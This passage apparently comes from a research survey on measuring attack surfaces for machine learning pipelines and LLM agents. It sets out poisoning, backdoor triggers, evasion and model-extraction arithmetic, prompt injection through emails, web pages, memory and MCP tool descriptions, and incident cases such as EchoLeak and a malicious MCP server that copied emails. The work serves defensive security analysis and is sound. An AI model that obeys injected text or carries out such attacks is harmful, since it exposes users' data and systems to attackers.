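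These differences between definitions can reverse a conclusion. If a programmer fixes the last bug in the online shop's server, the surface disappears under the "reachable vulnerabilities" definition but may not change under the "methods" definition. Installing a firewall adds to the surface only if the definition counts barriers. Theisen and colleagues recommend choosing the definition that suits the field and stating it, which would at least keep readers from comparing figures based on different definitions.

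Even researchers who agree on a definition may list different parts. Heumann, Keller and Türpe (2010) proposed a separate metric for web applications because earlier work had measured whole systems. Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021), in *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, built a list from 1,444 published reports of vulnerabilities and weaknesses. The list included 254 components they had not found in earlier research. Part of the difference again comes from their definition, which covers the targets of attacks and the mechanisms for reaching them as well as the entry points.

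### Three tests of a useful metric

Before anyone relies on a metric to choose or redesign a system, different people should get similar results when they measure the same system. The mail server measurements relied on code marked up by hand, and another team might have marked it differently. For their literature review, two of Theisen and colleagues classified the papers separately and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two teams could similarly measure one server separately and compare their lists of entry points.

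The results should also agree with expert judgement about whole systems. The Linux administrators commented on the parts of the formula, but they might still have disagreed with its rankings. A better test would be to have experts rank several servers before they saw the measurements.

Finally, the metric should predict real attacks. Researchers would have to fix the weights and measure the programs first, then record successful attacks over the following months. They would need to allow for popularity, since attackers prefer widely used software, and for patches and other defences. The weighted score should also predict attacks better than a plain count of entry points; otherwise the weights add nothing. A metric that passes only the first two tests can still help reviewers find exposed, highly privileged code, but a buyer can't use it to predict which of two products attackers will break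 into more often.

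## What is the attack surface of a classical machine learning pipeline?

An attacker can reach a classical machine learning pipeline through its training data, its model file, the inputs it scores and the answers it returns. Researchers have mapped these routes since at least 2006, but they have mostly measured a model's exposure by how much work an attack takes, such as how much the attacker must change an input or how many queries they must send.

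### Entry points at each stage

The mail filter is exposed at every stage from data collection to deployment:

| Stage | Entry or exit point | Who can reach it | Boundary crossed | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | `receive_mail`, for messages that customers later label | Anyone | Internet to training data | Poisoned model |
| Labelling | `take_user_report` | Registered customers | Customer account to training data | Poisoned model |
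| Training | `import_training_data`, plus any model or code the company downloads | Staff and outside suppliers | Supplier to training system | Hidden backdoor or lower accuracy |
| Deployment | `receive_mail` | Anyone | Internet to model input | Spam that passes as normal mail |
| Deployment | `return_score` | Customers who send themselves test messages | Model to customer | Copied model or leaked training data |

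An outsider can poison a spam filter without changing any labels in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack that used spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate email. Users would correctly report these messages as spam, and the filter would then learn to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and start sending real mail to the junk folder.

A *backdoor* is a kind of poisoning in which the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives them a label of the attacker's choice. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label and behaves normally until the trigger appears. For instance, a registered customer might mark many messages containing an odd phrase as "not spam", then put that phrase in real spam. The attacker needs access both to the training data and to the model's inputs once it is in use, so a list that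 treats each entry point separately would not show the connection between them.

A pipeline that retrains on new data gives attackers repeated chances to poison it. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) lists poisoning during retraining as a separate attack, and the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues cite all involved models that kept learning after release.

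The model file is an entry point whenever a company starts from someone else's model. Some backdoors survive when the company retrains the model's last layers on clean data. A supplier who controls the training code can also harm the model without changing any data, for example by manipulating the random numbers used in training so that the model does worse on chosen categories. Vassilev and colleagues call protection against such supply-chain attacks a critical open problem.

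*Evasion* attacks alter the inputs to a deployed model. Query-based attacks include model extraction, which copies the model, and membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. One simple method of membership inference works because training reduces the model's error on the examples it sees. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is below the average for training examples. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, correctly guessing that a patient's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

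Few real systems are open at every stage. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Companies generally let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, or gave them no access. All six attacks examined were possible somewhere in the sample, but academic papers often assumed attackers could alter more training data or send more queries than companies allowed.

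### Early threat models

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks by what they do to the learning system. A *causative* attack changes the training, while an *exploratory* attack only probes or analyses the trained system. Either kind may target one particular input or any input that works. The attacker may want to get harmful items through or to cause so many errors that the owner switches the system off. For example, padding spam with ordinary words is a causative attack meant to cause such errors.

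Ten years later, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) defined the attack surface in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* by following data through the whole system. In a self-driving car, light from a road sign reaches a camera, software turns it into pixels, the model labels the sign, and the car acts on the label. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps, including the first. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers printed altered images and photographed the printouts, and the model still misclassified them. The software metric would count the function that reads the camera, but anyone who can put a sticker on a road sign can change that function's input.

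### The Berryville Institute's 78 risks

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), written for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, contains a much longer list. It divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and identifies 78 risks.

Many of these risks don't involve an attacker. The list includes poisoned data and stolen models, but also results that nobody can reproduce, copyrighted material in the training data, and a translation system that learns from its own translations. McGraw and colleagues include design flaws because they regard security as a property of the whole system and think an unreliable system can't be secure. That approach is sensible for a design review, but it makes the list much broader than an attack surface.

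The total of 78 risks is also uncertain. The document labels 69 risks under the nine components and another 10 for the system as a whole, which makes 79. Two of the 69 have the same number, which may explain the difference. In slides from 2023, McGraw links the 78 risks to ten components, which suggests that the total includes the system-wide risks.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* praises the analysis as an important step but notes that the items overlap and are of different kinds. Insecure storage and loss of confidentiality, for example, are separate risks, although one can cause the other. Some items are things an attacker could do, some are failures, and others are effects of failures. Splitting one item in two would raise the total without making any system less secure.

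McGraw also gives data more weight than a plain count of risks does. In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, his personal estimate was that the data a system is trained, tested and operated on account for 60% or more of its security risk. The components for raw data, dataset assembly, datasets and inputs contain 33 of the 69 component risks, or 48%.

McGraw and colleagues discuss the attack surface only briefly. They name three surfaces (deployment, engineering and data sources) and assign no numbers to them. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) published a separate list of risks for LLMs in 2024.

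### How far must an input change?

Researchers who study evasion usually measure the smallest change that makes the model give the wrong answer. Suppose the mail filter rates two features of each message from 0 to 1. Feature *a* is the amount of sales language, and feature *b* is the share of links to unfamiliar sites. The filter calculates

score = 3*a* + 4*b*

and sends any message with a score above 4.6 to the junk folder. A spammer's message has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.9, so it scores 6.0. The spammer must reduce the score by 1.4. The smallest change depends on how one measures distance:

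| Measure of change | Smallest change needed | New *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any one feature (ℓ∞) | 0.20 | 0.600 and 0.700 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | 0.28 | 0.632 and 0.676 |
| Number of features changed (ℓ0) | 1 | 0.800 and 0.550 |

Each new message scores exactly 4.6 and reaches the inbox.

Real models have far more features, and an attacker who knows a model's parameters can calculate which way to change each one. Papernot and colleagues describe a method that made a model read a handwritten digit as a different digit of the attacker's choice 97% of the time. On average, it changed only 4% of an image's features, or about 31 of its 784 pixels.

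An attack can be hard even when the distance is small, because the spammer has to edit an email rather than a pair of numbers, and the email must still contain the link that makes money. Attackers also don't have to keep their changes small. Vassilev and colleagues report that people who evaded a commercial phishing detector used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

### How many queries does the attacker need?

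An attacker who can't see inside the model has to learn from its answers. Suppose a customer wants to copy the mail filter and knows that the score is a weighted sum of *a* and *b*, possibly plus a constant. There are three unknown numbers, so three well-chosen messages are enough:

- A message with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 scores 0, so the constant is 0.
- A message with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 scores 3, so the weight of *a* is 3.
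- A message with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 scores 4, so the weight of *b* is 4.

A filter of the same kind with 1,000 features would need 1,001 queries. After a few more queries to find the threshold, the customer could work out the easiest way to disguise spam without querying the filter again.

The attack is harder if the filter hides the score and shows only which folder a message lands in. The customer could still take one message from the junk folder and one from the inbox, then test a message halfway between them. Each test halves the remaining gap, so ten tests locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. But this finds only one point on the boundary, and an attacker may have to search in many directions to find the smallest change. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

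The number of queries is useful to a defender because the operator can limit it, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get around such limits. An attacker also may not need to query the target, because changes that fool one model often fool another. The attacker can train a substitute and practise on that.

### How much training data must the attacker control?

For poisoning, the usual measure is the attacker's share of the training data. Barreno and colleagues cite a limit that Kearns and Li proved. If a learning algorithm has to keep its error rate below ε whatever the attacker does, then the attacker's share must be less than

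ε / (1 + ε)

Suppose the mail filter trains on 10,000 messages and must misjudge fewer than 5% of them in use. The limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8% of the training messages, which is 476. The other 9,524 messages don't come from the attacker, and 5% of those is also 476. The attacker can therefore pick a type of message that makes up 5% of the other mail and submit 476 copies with the opposite label. The training data then contains equal numbers of both labels for that type, so no algorithm can determine from the data which label is right. A filter that picks the wrong one misjudges 5% of the mail and misses the target.

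This limit describes the worst case, and a clumsy attacker needs to change much more data. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment on one type of classifier in which an attacker who changed labels at random had to change about 40% of them to do serious damage. An attacker who concentrated on examples that the model classified confidently had to change 30%. Both figures are far above the 1% that Grosse and colleagues use as an example of what a company might expose.

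Barreno and colleagues also calculated the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a simple detector of unusual behaviour. The detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and treats everything inside as normal. It then retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker can shift the sphere by repeatedly submitting points at its edge. If the detector starts with *N* honest points, moving the sphere by *D* times its radius takes at least

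*N*(e^*D* − 1)

poisoned points. With 1,000 honest points, the attacker needs at least 1,719 to move the sphere by one radius and 6,390 to move it by two. The cost rises so steeply because the points already in the training data, including the attacker's own, hold the average in place. The calculation assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data, so a detector that also receives honest data would be harder to move.

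### Certified robustness

An attack that succeeds with a change of 0.28 shows that a change of that size is enough, but a later attack may succeed with a smaller one. Later attacks have repeatedly defeated published defences. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed 10 methods of detecting altered inputs and another that broke 13 defences.

A *certified robustness radius* is a distance around an input within which the model's answer is guaranteed to stay the same. For the two-feature filter, geometry shows that moving the spammer's message a straight-line distance of less than 0.28 cannot get it into the inbox, so 0.28 is also the certified radius for that message.

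Large neural networks are too complicated for this calculation. One alternative is randomised smoothing, in which the system adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the model's most common answer across them. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, one can prove that no small change to the original input would change the result. The guarantee usually covers only some inputs, and the noise tends to make the model less accurate.

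Similar guarantees exist against poisoning. Suppose a company splits its training data into 100 parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. If 70 models vote "spam" and 30 vote "not spam", an attacker who adds 19 poisoned examples can't change the outcome, because each example goes into one part and can change at most one vote. "Spam" still wins by at least 51 to 49.

### Why researchers could measure effort

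*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why classifiers suited this kind of measurement. The task was narrow, the attacker's goal was clear (usually a wrong label), and researchers could set a simple limit on the attack, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. The limit made sense because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier.

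The fixed format also let researchers search for strong attacks automatically. Every image has the same number of pixels, and an attacker who knows the model can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel affects the error. Success is easy to check because the output is a label or a score. The pipeline takes no further action itself, so researchers could stop measuring once they had that output.

Good measurements have not produced secure models. Rando and colleagues write that even resistance to small changes in an image remains largely unsolved. They also say that resisting pixel changes within a set limit is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because a model that passes this test may still fail against larger changes.

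In the software metric's terms, all these figures measure effort. They are more informative than access rights, because the spammer needs the same rights to send an email whether the filter is robust or fragile. But they describe a particular trained model, so the operator has to measure again after retraining. They also have no common unit, so a distance of 0.28, 1,001 queries and 4.8% of the training data can't be added into one score for the pipeline.

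### When a score triggers an action

The effort measures don't account for damage. A message that wrongly scores 4.7 causes little trouble if it goes to a junk folder that the customer checks, but it may cause a lot if the mail server deletes it. The change needed to push the score over the threshold is the same in both cases.

Papernot and colleagues give examples of systems that act automatically on a model's output. A network monitor may block all future traffic from an address once its model labels traffic from that address an attack. A self-driving car may stop when its model recognises a stop sign, so someone who can cause false detections could halt traffic on a motorway. McGraw and colleagues add that a model's mistakes can spread unnoticed when a larger system treats the model's output as fact.

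An attacker can sometimes exploit the action a pipeline takes on a model's output without fooling the model. Suppose the mail server blocks a sender after three of its messages score above 4.6. An attacker could send three obvious spam messages that forge a competitor's address as the sender. The filter would classify all three correctly, and the server would block the competitor. A test that measures how much an input must change before the model mislabels it would not detect this attack.

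Even so, the developers can list the possible consequences in advance, because the server's code can only deliver a message, move it to the junk folder or block its sender.

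## What entry points, channels and trust boundaries do threat models list for LLM applications?

A threat model describes who might attack a system, how they could reach it and what they could do there. Nearly every published threat model for LLM applications includes text that the model reads from web pages, emails or tools. The lists are otherwise hard to compare because some contain attacks or harms and others contain components, layers or stages of development. They also cover the ways into an application more fully than the ways out.

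### Lists of attacks and harms

The mail filter falls under the predictive half of NIST's taxonomy. The other half covers generative AI, including LLM applications. Vassilev and colleagues group attacks on generative AI under five headings. Four are attacker objectives: making the system unavailable, making it behave wrongly, extracting private information, and getting around the owner's restrictions on its use. The fifth is supply-chain attacks. An attack appears under every objective it can serve, so direct prompt injection appears four times.

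Both halves have the same format, so the index looks like a convenient way to compare LLM applications with classical pipelines. But the result depends on what one counts:

| What is counted in the index | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 16 | 20 |
| Different reference numbers | 15 | 13 |
| Different names | 13 | 13 |

Generative AI looks more exposed than predictive AI when counted by entries, less exposed when counted by reference numbers, and equally exposed when counted by distinct names. The counts of names and reference numbers differ because model poisoning appears under three headings in the predictive half and has a separate number under each.

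All these entries are kinds of attack, and none is an entry point. Vassilev and colleagues come closer with four capabilities that an attacker might have:

- control of some of the training data
- query access, which lets the attacker send input to the model
- resource control, which lets the attacker change documents or web pages that the model will read
- model control, which lets the attacker change the model's parameters

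In the support assistant, staff have query access, while strangers who write emails and customers who comment on help pages have resource control. Resource control covers both `read_email` and `fetch_page`, so removing one would still leave a developer with the same four capabilities to consider.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks ten risks for LLM applications. OWASP (2026) updated this *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August. The names and order below come from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the last column shows how varied the items are:

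| Rank | Risk | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Attack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Harm |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Design flaw: too many permissions or too much independence |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Source of components |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Attack |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Harm: runaway use of computing power or money |
| 7 | Misinformation | Harm |
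| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Harm: a leak of the system prompt or other hidden material |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Component: the retrieval index |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Design flaw at an exit |

The ranks don't measure how many entry points an item covers, and they don't simply reflect how often it appears in incidents. OWASP (2026) said it had tested its experts' views against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection stayed in first place even though, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, relatively few recorded incidents involved it. Misinformation ranked far higher in the incident record than in the experts' vote, according to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

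Invicti also quotes OWASP's description of the prompt injection surface as "everywhere a model reads untrusted input, which is to say everywhere". This is a fair warning to developers, but it doesn't identify anything they could count.

OWASP (2025) released a separate top ten for agents in December 2025. Its items are also risks, such as hijacking an agent's goal. Memory and context poisoning has its own entry. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* explains that it differs from an ordinary injection because the agent may act on the attacker's text weeks after the attacker writes it to memory, during an unrelated task.

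MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, another widely used list of techniques for attacking AI systems. Dehghantanha matched seven routes of attack on agents with entries in ATLAS and in OWASP's 2025 list, and the three schemes don't correspond one to one. OWASP's "prompt injection" matches the routes through content the model reads, memory, and messages between agents. "Excessive agency" matches those through tools, cloud services, and, again, messages between agents. ATLAS has no direct equivalent for malicious instructions that spread through a group of agents.

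Three of OWASP's 2025 items match none of the routes: sensitive information disclosure, system prompt leakage and misinformation. All three are results of an attack or a failure. OWASP's reference numbers are also unsafe to compare across years, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026.

### Lists of places where attackers get in

Dehghantanha's own list starts from the design of an agent. Its length varies, with ten attack surfaces in a diagram, eight "vectors" in a table, and seven groups in the text. The table has one more item than the text because it separates building the retrieval index from searching it. The eight vectors are prompts and other content, building the index, searching the index, tools, cloud services, memory, other agents, and the supply chain.

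For each vector, Dehghantanha lists the conditions an attacker typically needs. Poisoning the index requires a way to change its documents, and poisoning memory requires memory that the attacker can write to, directly or indirectly. These conditions serve the same purpose as access rights in the software metric but have no numerical values.

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Risky-Bench*, make the attacker's access part of the definition. They tested agents that order food, assist shoppers and book travel. They define an attack surface as an interface through which an attacker can influence a running agent, given a certain level of access. Their five surfaces fall into three levels:

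| Attacker's access | Attack surfaces |
|---|---|
| Can only provide input | User instructions; the external environment, such as product descriptions |
| Can change the agent's internal state | Memory; results from tools that don't interact with the external environment |
| Can change the agent's controls | The "codebase", meaning system-level prompts |

This is close to Manadhata and Wing's idea of effort, but the levels don't always fit a real application. In the support assistant, a customer might type instructions for the model into the address field of their own record, and `query_db` would return them unchanged. The customer would need only an account, even though a false result from `query_db` would seem to require access to the agent's internal state, because it reads the company's own database.

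Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, cover only applications that use MCP. They divide 23 attack vectors among four surfaces:

| Surface | What it includes | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Tool descriptions, parameters and results | 7 |
| Server | The server's code, login checks and dependencies | 6 |
| Composition | Interactions between several servers, tools or agents | 6 |
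| Transport | Messages and sessions between client and server | 4 |

Tool descriptions are an entry point in the tool interface that has no equivalent in the mail filter. Every MCP tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. The owner of a malicious server can put instructions in the description, where users don't see them. Acharya and Gupta cite a demonstration in which a "Fact of the Day" tool could send out a user's entire WhatsApp history. The owner can also change a description after the user has approved the tool, so checking it once isn't enough.

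Even researchers who study only MCP arrive at different totals. The earlier work that Acharya and Gupta review includes separate lists of 11 risk categories, 16 threat scenarios, 17 attack types and 20 attack types. Acharya and Gupta describe the classifications used by three of the MCP benchmarks as incompatible.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, instead divide the subject into eight lifecycle stages, from collecting training data to maintaining the finished application. They point out that "poisoning" alone is too vague, because an attacker might poison training data, a retrieval index, a tool description, a memory or a monitoring log. Each of these has a different owner and needs a different defence. A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model controls its own index but usually not the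 model's training data.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers, arguing that designers can't tell from a list of attack types where to put a defence. For example, one real attack used a malicious MCP server to copy emails secretly to an outsider, and another used a project file to run code through a coding assistant. Both came under OWASP's "Insecure Plugin Design" category, which is not in the 2026 list. Chu assigns them to separate layers because the email attack calls for checking installed components, while the coding attack calls for isolating what the tools produce.

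### Why the totals can't be compared

The lists have between four and twenty items, and each has its own unit:

| List | Date | What one item is | Number | Are exits listed? | Are trust boundaries listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, generative AI | March 2025 | An attack under one heading | 20 | In the text, under output handling | Not as items |
| OWASP, agents | December 2025 | A risk | 10 | Not as items | Not as items |
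| Dehghantanha | March 2026 | A numbered surface, or a vector | 10 or 8 | Partly, as tools and cloud services | Yes, in the text |
| Chu | April 2026 | A layer | 7 | Partly, in the tool layer | Yes, one for each layer |
| Acharya and Gupta | April 2026 | A part of an MCP system | 4 | Yes, as leaks through other tools and servers | Yes, in a formal model |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2026 | An interface open to influence | 5 | No | No, but they list access levels |
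| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | June 2026 | A stage of development or use | 8 | Not as a stage | Yes, the stages serve as boundaries |
| OWASP, LLM applications | August 2026 | A risk of any kind | 10 | Yes, improper output handling | Not as items |

The counts of ten attack surfaces for an agent and four for an MCP connection depend on how each threat model groups its vectors. Acharya and Gupta list seven vectors under the tool interface alone, while Dehghantanha's single "tool" vector covers file access, web browsing and running code.

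The totals also stay the same when an application changes. If the support assistant's developers removed `send_email`, a stranger would lose the most direct way to get a customer's record out of the company, but every total in the table would stay the same because the assistant would still have tools. Adding fifty tools wouldn't change the totals either.

Tools are gaining more power to act. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of 177,436 MCP tools in which the share of tools that can change something outside the application rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. A framework with four surfaces would have listed four at both dates, so the number of surfaces would not reflect this change.

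### The Berryville Institute's 81 risks

The same problem affects the one pair of lists that seems to compare LLMs directly with ordinary machine learning. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning identified 78 risks for a generic machine learning system in 2020 and 81 for LLMs in an analysis published in January 2024. The difference is under 4%, which might suggest that LLMs are hardly more exposed.

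But Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) reports that the researchers built the LLM list on the earlier list of 78, so the two totals aren't independent and their similarity is unsurprising. McGraw, the institute's co-founder, describes the work as adapting the original list to a more specific use of machine learning.

The risks differ in who can address them. McGraw places 23 of the 81 risks, or 28%, inside the "black box" of the vendor's foundation model, the general-purpose model on which other companies build applications. Those companies usually have little information about how the vendor collected and cleaned the training data. The mail filter's owner can inspect suspicious training messages and retrain the model, whereas the support assistant's developers can only choose another vendor or limit what the model can do. McGraw concludes that regulators should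 set rules for the vendors' models rather than for the people who use them.

The figure of 81 also doesn't describe any particular application. McGraw offers the list as a baseline for examining the design of a specific system, which is reasonable because an analyst can discard the risks that don't apply. But counting the remaining risks would still give a leaked system prompt the same weight as a leaked customer database.

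### What crosses the trust boundaries

Dehghantanha describes two boundaries that apply to almost any agent. Outside content crosses the first when it enters the context window, and the model's output crosses the second when it reaches something that can act on it, such as a database or a program that runs code. The mail filter has both boundaries, but only a score crosses the second. In the support assistant, the model's output can include a database query or an email, so the receiving program has far more to check.

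Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted generator of code whose output other software must validate, but also includes the model's parameters and the system prompt in the *trusted computing base*, the set of parts whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. These positions are compatible because an attacker can steer the output without altering the model. However, they make it hard to give the model a single level of trust, the way the software metric assigns a privilege to a function.

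Chu's trust boundaries are assumptions about what each layer can safely believe:

| Layer | What it trusts | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The model's parameters and safety training | A backdoor from training |
| Cognitive | The agent's own reasoning | Text that diverts the agent's plan |
| Memory | Whatever it retrieves | A false entry stored for later use |
| Tool execution | Tool results, as facts | Instructions hidden in a web page |
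| Coordination | Messages from other agents, according to their role | Malicious instructions that spread between agents |
| Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | A malicious MCP server |
| Governance | Logs, as a true record of what the agent intended | Harm that nobody can trace to its cause |

Some of these are boundaries in the usual sense, between two parties, as when one agent sends a message to another. But at the cognitive layer, the agent trusts its own earlier output, so there is no boundary between parties where a program could check a password or reject a message.

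Chu also argues that a defence at one layer can't detect an attack at another. For example, a filter on tool results can't detect a backdoor in the model's parameters. The proof assumes that the layers share no data and that the attacker puts the harmful material into only one of them. But in an LLM application, the same text often passes through several layers. An agent might use `read_email` to read a hostile message and then save part of it in memory, and a filter on incoming email could stop that attack before it reached the memory. Chu's three main examples of multi-stage attacks each cross at least two layers. The argument is a good reason not to rely on a single filter, but it doesn't show that the layers of a working agent are separate.

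### Translating the lists into functions, channels and data

Manadhata and Wing's three categories (functions, channels and untrusted data items) provide a common unit for much of this material. The table sorts the main resources from the lists into these categories. It leaves out OWASP's list for agents, whose entries overlap heavily with the others.

| Resource | Place in the software metric | Example in the support assistant | Which lists include it |
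|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Arrive through a direct entry point | `staff_chat` | All except Acharya and Gupta |
| Outside content read at run time | Arrives through a direct entry point; a stored page or email is also a data item | `read_email`, `fetch_page` | All |
| Retrieval index | Data item | An index of help pages | Most |
| Memory | Data item | Notes saved from earlier conversations | Most, but not the index by Vassilev and colleagues |
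| Tool descriptions | Data item | The text that tells the model what `query_db` does | Acharya and Gupta, Chu, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang |
| System prompts and configuration | Data item, if an attacker can read or change it | The system prompt | Several, mostly as something for insiders to change or outsiders to steal |
| Connections to servers or other agents | Channel | An MCP connection | Acharya and Gupta, Dehghantanha, Chu |
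| Models and packages from suppliers | Data item, if an attacker can change it | The vendor's model | All except Zheng and colleagues |
| Rendered output | Leaves through a direct exit point | `render_reply` | Vassilev and colleagues, OWASP |

Outside content is the only resource that appears in every list. User messages are in all of them except Acharya and Gupta's, whose framework starts at the connection to a tool. It is unsurprising that all the lists include outside content, since anyone who studies prompt injection has to include the places where the injected text arrives.

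An LLM application puts tool descriptions into the model's context window, which makes them an entry point. Whoever controls the server that supplies a description can influence the model, even if the model never calls that tool. Developers can easily miss this because tool descriptions look like part of the program, and in ordinary software the computer never acts on a function's documentation.

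The threat models cover rendered output least. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an application may put a model's output into a web page, or turn it into a command that runs without human supervision. OWASP ranks improper output handling last in its list of ten. Zheng and colleagues' five surfaces are all places where an attacker puts something into the system. A developer who relied only on those five could examine every input to the support assistant and miss the possible leak through links in `render_reply`.

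### What doesn't fit the software metric

Planning has no obvious place in the triple. A simple agent might use one function to send text to the model for planning, choosing a tool and reviewing its work. The metric would count that function once, as an indirect entry point, although Chu distinguishes attacks on the agent's reasoning from attacks through its tools. An attack that changes the plan adds no function or channel, and it adds a data item only if the agent saves the plan where an attacker can read or change it.

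The software metric also misses the risk from combinations of tools. Acharya and Gupta give the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email. Neither is malicious, but an attacker who can make the model use one after the other can steal a file. The metric's sum is the same whether or not data can pass from the file tool to the email tool.

The metric can represent excessive agency by giving the same function a higher damage potential, which makes it a weight rather than a separate resource. For example, `query_db` is more dangerous when the agent logs in to the database as an administrator than when it can read only a single customer's record.

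Some other items fall outside the metric. Misinformation can be a problem without an attacker. Chu's governance layer includes cases where investigators can't tell who was responsible for an action. A function that writes logs may be an exit point, but a missing or misleading record is not a function, channel or data item. These concerns may belong in a risk assessment, but an attack surface measurement isn't flawed for omitting them.

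### Which entry points researchers have studied

One could try to weight an entry point by the number of papers about it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examined 86 papers on threats to agents. Twelve described no particular entry point, and the survey sorted the other 74 by eight entry points. A paper could count towards more than one.

| Entry point | Papers |
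|---|---|
| User's query or system prompt | 42 |
| Tool responses | 24 |
| The environment, such as web pages and screenshots | 20 |
| Retrieved documents | 17 |
| Messages between agents | 5 |
| Reflection, the agent's review of its own work | 0 |

The survey lists the query and the system prompt as separate entry points, and persistent memory as the eighth. One attack on memory used only ordinary queries to plant false records in a store shared with other users.

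These figures show where researchers have worked, which may be quite different from where applications are weak. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that queries and system prompts dominate because they are convenient to study. A researcher can test them without setting up tools, memory or a second agent. Only five papers cover messages between agents, so we have much less evidence about that route, but this is no reason to give it a low weight.

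The zero for reflection follows partly from what the survey counts. An agent writes its own reflections, so an outsider normally has to influence them through some other entry point. For example, Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack that entered through retrieved text, rewriting it in a different tone to change how thoroughly an agent checked its conclusions. Some agents used up to 194% more tokens on checking, and others stopped too early and became less accurate.

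Shahriar and colleagues also sorted 78 papers by the stage at which the agent failed. The agent failed while reasoning in 54 papers, while choosing an action in 41 and during retrieval in only 5. Retrieved documents were an entry point in 17 papers, so retrieval looks far more important when papers are counted by entry point than by stage of failure. The retriever may work correctly when it returns a poisoned document, which misleads the agent only when the agent chooses its next action.

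The totals also depend on the choice of category. Shahriar and colleagues discuss an attack through MCP tool descriptions under the category of tool responses, although a model can receive a description before it calls any tool. Acharya and Gupta treat descriptions and results as two separate vectors.

Chu sorted 116 papers by layer and by the delay between planting an attack and its effect, making 144 assignments because some papers belonged in several categories. Only nine of those assignments were for attacks on coordination, the ecosystem or governance that take effect in a later session or have no fixed time limit. This fits Shahriar and colleagues' low count for messages between agents. But Chu did the sorting alone and didn't test whether a second person would agree, so small differences between categories mean little.

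## Which entry points and channels appear in incident reports?

Of the 14 cases below, five are real attacks, seven are researchers' demonstrations and two are accidents. Researchers who attack LLM applications usually do it with text that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Most of the real attackers in these cases relied on malicious software packages or stolen credentials instead, and two of them then used the victim's own AI tools.

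### Fourteen cases

The first three cases involve older machine learning systems, and the rest involve LLM applications. The cases cover a wide range of entry points, so the proportions in the table don't show how common each kind of incident is.

| Case | Entry point | Who could reach it | Trust boundary crossed | Exit channel or action | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Messages to a chatbot | Any Twitter user | Public to the bot's behaviour | Public posts | Real attack |
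| Cylance antivirus, 2019 | Scanned files | Anyone who could get a file onto the computer | Outside file to model input | A "safe" verdict | Demonstration |
| Proofpoint mail filter, 2019 | Incoming email | Anyone | Internet to model input | Spam scores in email headers | Demonstration |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | Email | Anyone | Internet to context window | A link that the user clicks | Demonstration |
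| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Anyone | Internet to context window | An automatic outbound request | Demonstration |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Email | Anyone | Internet to context window | A web request by the agent | Demonstration |
| Nx, 2025 | Software package | Holder of a stolen publishing credential | Supplier to developer's computer | Public code repositories | Real attack |
| `postmark-mcp`, 2025 | MCP server | Its publisher | Supplier to user's tools | Hidden copies of emails | Real attack |
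| Cline, 2026 | Title of a bug report | Anyone with a GitHub account | Public web page to context window | Commands on the build system | Real attack |
| Police tip form, 2026 | Web page | The page's owner | Test to public website | A web form | Accident |
| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Instructions for a test | Those running the test | Test to the internet | Attacks on outside systems | Accident |
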